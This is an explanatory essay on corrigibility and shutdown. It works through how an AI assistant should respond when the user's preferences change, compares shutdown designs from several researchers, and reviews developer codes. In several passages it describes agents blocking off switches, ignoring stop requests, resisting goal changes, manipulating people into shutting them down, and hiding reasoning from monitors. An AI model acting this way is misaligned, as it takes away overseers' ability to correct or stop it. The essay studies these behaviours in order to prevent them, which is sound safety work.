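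A gain of 0.08 is still smaller than the penalty of 0.1 assumed earlier for asking a question. But if the assistant gets a reliable answer and then orders dinner itself without new evidence, its belief that she still prefers the same kind of food falls to 0.95 for the next dinner, 0.905 for the second and 0.86 for the third. By then, deferring gains about 0.14, so the assistant should ask again. An assistant that assumed her tastes were fixed would never ask again after a fully reliable answer.

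Drift also means that deferring can be the better choice even if Alice makes more mistakes. If she answers wrongly with probability *m*, deferring is worth *p* − *m*, which is more than ordering without asking is worth as long as *m* is less than 1 − *p*. With a 5% chance of a switch, deferring is better if she is wrong less than about 7.7% of the time, compared with about twice in a billion if her tastes are fixed. In the running example, though, she orders the wrong kind of dinner 27% of the time. Drift at this rate therefore gives the assistant a reason to defer only if she answers direct questions much more carefully than she orders.

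The assistant's goal also has to refer to her current preferences. If the goal is to serve the preferences she had in January, the assistant can learn them once and has no reason to ask again when she changes her mind in June. It must also expect her preferences to change, or it will dismiss her first refusals as mistakes.

Drift only partly answers Arbital's argument. It gives the assistant a lasting reason to find out what Alice wants, but not always a reason to let her switch it off. An assistant that read her messages and watched her eat might keep up with her tastes without ever deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and only then decide. Drift can strengthen this incentive, since an assistant that has to keep learning gains more by staying on. Drift also doesn't add hypotheses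 that the designers left out. For example, an assistant that considers only changes between vegetarian food and meat will never conclude that Alice wants no dinner.

Asking Alice a question can also change what she prefers, as Neth points out, whereas Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence doesn't. Suppose the assistant asks, "Vegetarian, as usual?" On evenings when she would otherwise prefer meat, this wording persuades her to prefer vegetarian food half the time. With a 5% chance of a switch, deferring is now worth about 0.96 instead of 0.92, so the gain from asking rises from 0.077 to about 0.115. A third of that gain comes from changing her mind. The assistant would ask more often and seem more deferential, but a neutral version of the same question would score lower.

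## Whether the agent should stop or switch itself off when people change their minds

By December, Alice has taken up cooking, and this week she has left three of the assistant's dinners in the fridge without telling it why. If the assistant correctly infers that her preferences have changed, it can still respond in at least five ways.

| Response | What the assistant does | When it makes sense |
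|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Keeps ordering dinner | The signs probably reflect a slip or a mood, or stopping would do more harm than another dinner |
| Ask | Finds out what she wants before ordering again | She can answer reliably, and the question is little trouble |
| Stop this activity | Orders no more dinners but keeps doing its other jobs | She doesn't want dinners but does want some of the rest |
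| Switch to what she now wants | Orders ingredients for her to cook | It has good evidence of what she wants instead |
| Self-shutdown | Switches itself off | She wants nothing it could do, or nobody can trust it to find out what she wants |

If Alice no longer likes the dinners her assistant orders, it has a reason to stop ordering them. It has a much weaker reason to switch itself off, because uneaten dinners are little evidence about its other jobs, such as ordering groceries or checking labels for peanuts. An agent that stays on can still do nothing, so staying on is never worse than being off, as long as the agent chooses well and its presence does no harm. Switching itself off makes sense when one of these conditions fails, for example if Alice wants nothing from the assistant and resents its camera in her kitchen, or if the assistant is bad at finding out what she wants.

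Suppose the assistant could send Alice boxes of ingredients. A box is worth 10 to her if she wants it and −5 if she doesn't, and she wants one 30% of the time. An assistant that reliably finds out when she wants a box gives her 3 units per occasion on average. One that assumes people who cook always want ingredients sends a box every time and gives her −0.5 on average. She would be better off with this assistant switched off, but it can't detect the harm. If it could tell how often she didn't want the boxes, it would stop sending them and wouldn't need to switch itself off. An agent's judgement is therefore least reliable when self-shutdown would help most, so Alice still needs an off switch that she controls.

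### When to ask and when to stop

Suppose Alice asked the assistant to arrange a party for Saturday, and her replies about it have since grown curt. Based on those replies, the assistant estimates that the party's utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere from −60 to 40. For simplicity, assume the assistant has no other job, so calling off the party is equivalent to switching itself off.

Carrying on is worth −10, the midpoint of the range, and self-shutdown is worth 0. If the assistant asks Alice and does as she says, there is a 40% chance that she still wants the party, which is then worth 20 on average. Asking is therefore worth 8. If she answers wrongly with probability *e*, she sometimes cancels a party she would have enjoyed and sometimes lets an unwanted one go ahead:

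value of asking = 0.4 × (1 − *e*) × 20 − 0.6 × *e* × 30 = 8 − 26*e*

Switching itself off is the better choice for the agent if Alice is wrong more than about 31% of the time. Doubts about her answers favour stopping here because the party looks bad, whereas in the earlier hotel example they favoured acting without asking.

This assumes that stopping does no harm, which may be true on Wednesday. By Saturday afternoon, the guests are on their way. If the assistant shuts down without telling anyone, they will arrive to find no food, which is worth −15 to Alice. Carrying on, at −10, is now better than shutting down, and asking is slightly better than either. Alice will let the party go ahead if it is worth more than −15 to her. This has a 55% chance of being true, and the party is then worth 12.5 on average, so asking is worth 0.55 × 12.5 − 0.45 × 15, or about 0.1.

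| Loss from stopping | Carry on | Shut down unannounced | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | −10 | −5 | 5.1 |
| 15 | −10 | −15 | 0.1 |
| 30 | −10 | −30 | −5.5 |

The wording of the question matters too. If the assistant asks only whether Alice still wants a party, she will say no whenever the party's utility is below 0, and asking will be worth −1. To get the 0.1, the assistant has to tell her what would happen if it stopped now. The loss from stopping also changes what the assistant should do when it can't rely on her answers. On Saturday, it should carry on if she is wrong more than about 40% of the time, whereas on Wednesday the same error rate would have been a reason to shut down.

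An agent can often reduce the loss by stopping more carefully. If the assistant messages the guests and cancels the caterer before switching itself off, the loss might fall from 15 to 5, and stopping would be better than carrying on. Benavoli and colleagues similarly point out that people can safely switch off an autopilot because a qualified pilot is there to take over, and that a system without such a person needs a fail-safe state.

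It also helps if an agent raises its concerns before it starts a task. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives this advice and compares the model with a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about rather than stop partway through. Alice's assistant should have asked about the party on Wednesday.

The last row of the table shows that obedience and good judgement may not be enough. Alice makes no mistakes and the assistant does exactly as she says, but she still expects to lose 5.5 units. In 2023, Carey and Everitt proved that an agent does no net harm on average if it stops when told, the person tells it to stop whenever that would be better than carrying on, and stopping immediately does no harm on average. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates these conditions. The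 third fails on Saturday, when stopping immediately does harm on average.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the agent eventually shuts down. The paper notes that an agent meeting this definition could still resist for a while or improperly influence the decision. If Alice told it to stop at noon, it could hold the party anyway and switch itself off at midnight.

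### What initial, current and final preferences recommend

The agent's response also depends on whose preferences it serves. Suppose Alice wanted diet dinners in January and told the assistant to ignore her if she later changed her mind. In June, she no longer wants diet dinners.

| Situation | Serving initial preferences | Serving current preferences | Serving final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
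| In December, she still doesn't want the dinners | Carry on | Stop in June | Stop in June, or never start if it foresaw the change |
| In December, she is glad of the dinners again | Carry on | Stop in June | Carry on |
| In June, she tells it to switch itself off, but its goal favours more dinners | Refuse, unless she also wanted in January to be able to stop it | Comply, unless it thinks the request is a mistake | Comply only if it expects her to approve in December |
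| It can influence her | It gains by keeping her from wanting to stop it | It gains by making her like the dinners again | It gains by making her glad, in December, that it ignored her |

None of these objectives guarantees that the assistant will obey a shutdown request. An assistant that serves current preferences comes closest, because the request is strong evidence of what Alice wants now. But if the assistant has seen her content on twenty evenings and is nearly certain that she likes the dinners, it may dismiss the request as a mistake.

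Designers can avoid part of this conflict by separating the preferences that determine dinner from the authority to stop the agent. In January, Alice could reasonably have wanted both a strict diet and a working off switch. The assistant would then refuse to order her a burger in June but would let her switch it off and order one herself. The off switch protects her from a bad rule or a faulty assistant, though it also makes the January rule easy to escape.

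### Divided groups, moods and repeated reversals

When an agent serves many people, some may change their minds while others don't. Suppose a dinner service sends the same weekly stew to 100 customers. Sixty no longer like it and lose 1 unit of value each from every delivery, while the other 40 love it and gain 3 each. If the service continues for everyone, the total value per delivery is 120 − 60, or 60. If it switches itself off because most customers dislike the stew, the total is 0. If it stops deliveries only to the 60, the total is 120.

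This solution doesn't work when everyone has to share the result, as when the service can cook only one dish for a communal table. A vote would then stop the service from cooking stew, while adding up utilities would have it continue. The agent again faces the earlier problems of voting and of comparing people's utilities, and it can't solve them by detecting the change more accurately.

A group also has to decide who can switch the agent off. If any of the 100 customers could shut down the whole service, and each did so by mistake on one day in a hundred, somebody would shut it down on about 63% of days. If all 100 had to agree, one satisfied customer could keep a harmful service running. A more workable arrangement would let each customer stop her own dinners and let a few named people stop the whole service.

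Moods matter less if people can easily undo a stop. Suppose Alice snaps that she is sick of these dinners, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance she will want them again tomorrow. A dinner is worth 1 when she wants it and −1 when she doesn't, and thirty evenings remain.

| Response | Expected utility over thirty evenings |
|---|---|
| Carry on regardless | 0.7 × (29 − 1) − 0.3 × 30 = 10.6 |
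| Switch itself off for good | 0 |
| Skip tonight and ask tomorrow | 0.7 × 29 = 20.3 |

The assistant should therefore do as she says tonight, even though it thinks her mood will probably pass. It should delay only the steps that are hard to reverse, such as cancelling a yearly contract or deleting what it has learned about her tastes.

Repeated reversals are harder to handle when each one is expensive. Suppose Alice alternates between wanting dinners for *n* evenings and not wanting them for *n* evenings, and every stop or restart loses her 2 units in fees. An assistant that follows each reversal gives her *n* − 4 units per cycle, which is 6 if she reverses every ten evenings but −1 if she reverses every three. Ordering throughout would give her *n* − *n*, or 0, but this doesn't justify ignoring her requests to stop, because staying stopped is also worth 0 and doesn't override her. If she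 reverses so often that following her leaves her worse off, the assistant should stay stopped and ask her for a standing rule, such as dinners only on weekdays.

An assistant that has switched itself off can't notice if the person changes their mind again. This is another reason for it to pause rather than shut down when someone's preferences are unstable, unless that person has asked for a shutdown.

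### Making shutdown independent of inferred preferences

So far, the assistant has stopped because it inferred that Alice wanted it to. Several researchers have proposed designs in which the agent accepts shutdown even if its beliefs about people are wrong. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets three requirements. The agent should shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause that press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

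Under these requirements, the agent shouldn't arrange its own shutdown when people lose interest. Thornley explains why in a separate essay, also called *The Shutdown Problem*. An agent that prefers being off is less useful, and it could get itself switched off by behaving so badly that people press the button. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it.

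*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) shows why simple rewards and penalties don't produce the right behaviour. In its example, an agent must cross a tile to reach a target, and it may receive a shutdown request on that tile. It can take a detour to press a button that blocks these requests. If designers forbid the agent to refuse a request, it presses the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it keeps returning to the tile until it receives a request.

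### Putting shutdown above the task

Nayebi's design ranks five aims, from highest to lowest: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. It weights them so that the agent never gives up deference for the sake of the others.

Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and every irreversible action receives the full penalty. Weights of 44, 30, 22, 21 and 1 then meet the paper's conditions. The agent scores 44 for waiting for the person's decision and −44 for acting alone, a difference of 88. It could gain at most 44 on truthfulness, 21 on irreversible effects and 20 on the task by acting alone. These gains total 85, which is less than 88, so the agent waits.

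Self-shutdown also scores −44, so the agent asks the person however often they make mistakes. If Alice is wrong about Wednesday's party 40% of the time, asking is worth −2.4 to her and self-shutdown is worth 0, but this agent still asks. She keeps control of it but does worse than she would with an agent that switched itself off.

The design also has to work when the agent has learned its aims imperfectly. Nayebi proves a limit on the chance of a failure in a single decision, which with these weights is 5/3 of a combined measure of the agent's errors. To guarantee a failure chance of at most 10%, the combined error must be no more than 0.06, on a scale where waiting scores 44. Larger gaps between the weights would allow larger errors.

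Benavoli and colleagues work out how large a bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction would have to be. Suppose the bonus is 50 and each stew scores 8. An assistant with six stews left to order will stop when told, because it gives up only 48 points by stopping. With seven left, it would give up 56, so it carries on. A larger bonus has the same problem, because a long enough task will always be worth more.

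They therefore give the instruction lexical priority. The agent compares its options on obedience first, and considers dinners only when its options are equally obedient, so no number of dinners can make up for ignoring an instruction. Obedience means being in whichever state the person has asked for, on or off, so the agent has no reason to cause its own shutdown either.

Benavoli and colleagues think designers should build in this ranking, because an agent may not learn it from people's choices. Suppose an assistant's training records show whether people preferred it on or off on 100 occasions, but not what they had told it to do. If they preferred it on 90 times, it may learn only that people prefer it to be on. It would then have a reason to resist when somebody told it to switch off.

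Ranking a rule strictly above all others is risky when the rule is vague. If "do not kill" came first and the agent took it literally, it could never drive a car, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues argue that shutdown is easier to rank first because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. This is a good reason to treat shutdown differently from most moral rules, but only if engineers have made stopping safe.

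### Removing the reason to resist

Hudson's solution to the tile problem leaves the agent's original goal mostly intact. First, it lets the agent refuse shutdown requests without penalty, so the agent gains nothing by taking a detour to block them. It then scores each plan by how good that plan would be if the agent refused every request, whether or not the agent actually does. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting requests.

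Suppose the target is worth 10, or 9 if the agent takes the detour, and there is a 50% chance of a shutdown request on the tile. The bonus in the table is 0.1.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block requests first, and refuse any that arrive | 9 | 9 |
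| Block requests first, and accept any that arrive | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown on the way. It receives its score when it chooses the plan, so it loses nothing if somebody then stops it. The off-switch theorem applies only to an agent that already serves the person's preferences, but this method could also work on an assistant that only counts stews. The agent must lose at least a little by blocking requests, though, or it has no reason to avoid blocking them.

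In Hudson's experiments with simple grids, agents given standard training resisted changes to their goals, while agents trained with the transformed goals accepted them. Hudson also tried a version on language models, using only instructions in their prompts. The models became much less likely to disguise their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

The drawback is that the agent plans as if nobody will stop it. It might buy a year of non-refundable dinners at a discount, even if it knew that Alice would probably cancel in June. Hudson relies on the original goal to ensure that stopping does no harm and that people know enough to decide when to stop the agent, so designers still have to get that part of the goal right.

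Thornley proposes removing the agent's preference for a longer life. The agent can prefer one three-day plan to another, but it has no preference between a plan that ends after one day and one that ends after two. Making either of those plans slightly better doesn't create a preference, as with the gaps in people's own rankings.

Suppose an assistant can block the off switch, but would lose 1 unit tonight by doing so. It will gain 2 units tomorrow if it is still on. The chance that Alice will switch it off after tonight is 90% if it leaves the switch alone and 10% if it blocks the switch.

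| Action | Total if it runs for one evening | Total if it runs for two | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the switch | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the expected totals and blocks the switch. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Leaving the switch alone is better by 1 unit whether the assistant runs for one evening or two, so the assistant doesn't block it. As in Hudson's method, this works only if the agent loses at least a little by interfering with the switch.

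Thorstad objects that an agent often should try to last longer, because it can then do more good. In a later study, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid and to choose short and long games equally often. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, such an agent averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. Thorstad compares this with arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because you will have more money if you don't, whether or not you are jailed. This is a bad argument because not paying makes jail more likely.

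For Alice's assistant, this loss could be small, since she can decide each month whether to keep it running. It would be much larger for a robot that has to avoid accidents and keep itself charged while nobody is watching. Hudson also objects that Thornley's agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty, so it may prepare for a future it will almost certainly not have.

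### An agent that wants to be off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People make it useful by keeping it from shutting itself down until it has completed tasks for them. Alice's assistant might have to order good dinners for a month before she gave it access to its off button.

The goal of being shut down is easier to define than human well-being, and an agent that reaches it can do no further harm. By contrast, an agent whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips might keep checking and making more, in case it had miscounted. Shutdown-seeking could also reveal dangerous abilities. If designers lock the off button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, an agent that learns to hack should use that skill to switch itself off.

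The main objection is that the agent may get people to switch it off by manipulating them or behaving badly. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures instead. They suggest responding by slowly reducing its computing power, so that misbehaving would be a slower route to shutdown than doing the work. They also suggest using such agents mainly to test development methods, then giving other goals to the agents people actually use. That would make the final agents more useful but remove the built-in warning.

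How a shutdown-seeking agent behaves depends on the details of its goal. An agent that seeks temporary shutdown may first protect itself against people who might disable it permanently while it is off. An agent that wants to press the shutdown button, rather than to be off, may disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. One that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy them too. A shutdown-seeking agent may also resist people who want to change its goal, because the new goal would make it less likely to shut down.

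Such an agent would switch itself off if Alice let it reach the button, whether she had lost interest in its dinners or loved them. Its shutdown therefore wouldn't be a response to her change of mind.

| Design | If Alice tells it to switch off | If she loses interest but says nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayebi's ranked aims | It stops | It keeps proposing dinners and waiting for her answer | It waits even when stopping would be better for her |
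| Lexical priority for shutdown | It stops | It does what it believes she prefers | Stopping must be safe |
| Hudson's transformation | It stops | It does whatever its original goal favours | It doesn't prepare for being stopped |
| Thornley's incomplete preferences | It won't pay to avoid shutdown | It does whatever its goal favours | It gives up the benefits of lasting longer |
| Shutdown-seeking | It stops | It switches itself off if it can | It may misbehave to get switched off |

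All five designs are meant to make the agent accept a shutdown request, but none gives it information about which dinners Alice no longer wants. The agent still has to infer her preferences if it is to stop one activity, or switch to another, before she asks.

Thorstad argues that the right response to a request also depends on the circumstances, so he asks for compliance only in specified circumstances. In the party example, the same sudden shutdown is harmless on Wednesday but harmful on Saturday. But an agent that decides for itself when a request applies can be wrong about the circumstances, just as it can be wrong about what people want. Where stopping is dangerous, it is safer for people to decide the exceptions in advance and prepare a way to stop safely, as they do with the autopilot.

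### What developers require

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must not start pursuing goals on their own, escalate their own access, or keep working autonomously after their authorization expires. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that a model should fail a task if it can complete it only by breaking the code.

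The code ranks above the instructions of the businesses that deploy the models, and those instructions rank above users' instructions. Neither businesses nor users can remove the requirements for human control. If a user told a model to ignore all shutdown requests, the model would have to disregard that instruction, even if she sincerely meant it.

Anthropic's constitution similarly asks Claude to comply if the company genuinely wants it to pause or stop. Claude may say it disagrees, but it shouldn't ignore the instruction or work against it. Anthropic reasons that stopping, which it calls a "null action", is rarely harmful and that the ability to invoke it is an important safety mechanism. For now, the constitution gives this kind of oversight priority over Claude's own ethical judgement, because training may have given a model mistaken values without anybody noticing. Unlike the off-switch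 game, this reasoning gives an agent grounds to accept shutdown even when it is confident that the person is wrong.

For ordinary changes of mind, the constitution relies more on Claude's judgement. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and should respect people's right to decide things about their own lives. If it doubts whether to continue, it should prefer cautious steps, such as raising concerns or declining to proceed, over drastic action of its own.

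Rules like these describe what developers want, but Thorstad notes that some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Microsoft has not yet trained any models on its draft code and plans to use a revised version from 2027. The company calls the code a "north star" and accepts that writing down objectives isn't enough to ensure that models follow them, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*.

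Microsoft's rule about expired authorization could also help when people change their minds without saying so. If Alice authorizes dinners one month at a time, an assistant she has forgotten about can send her at most a month of unwanted dinners. It then stops unless she renews the authorization, even if it has misunderstood why the dinners are still in the fridge.
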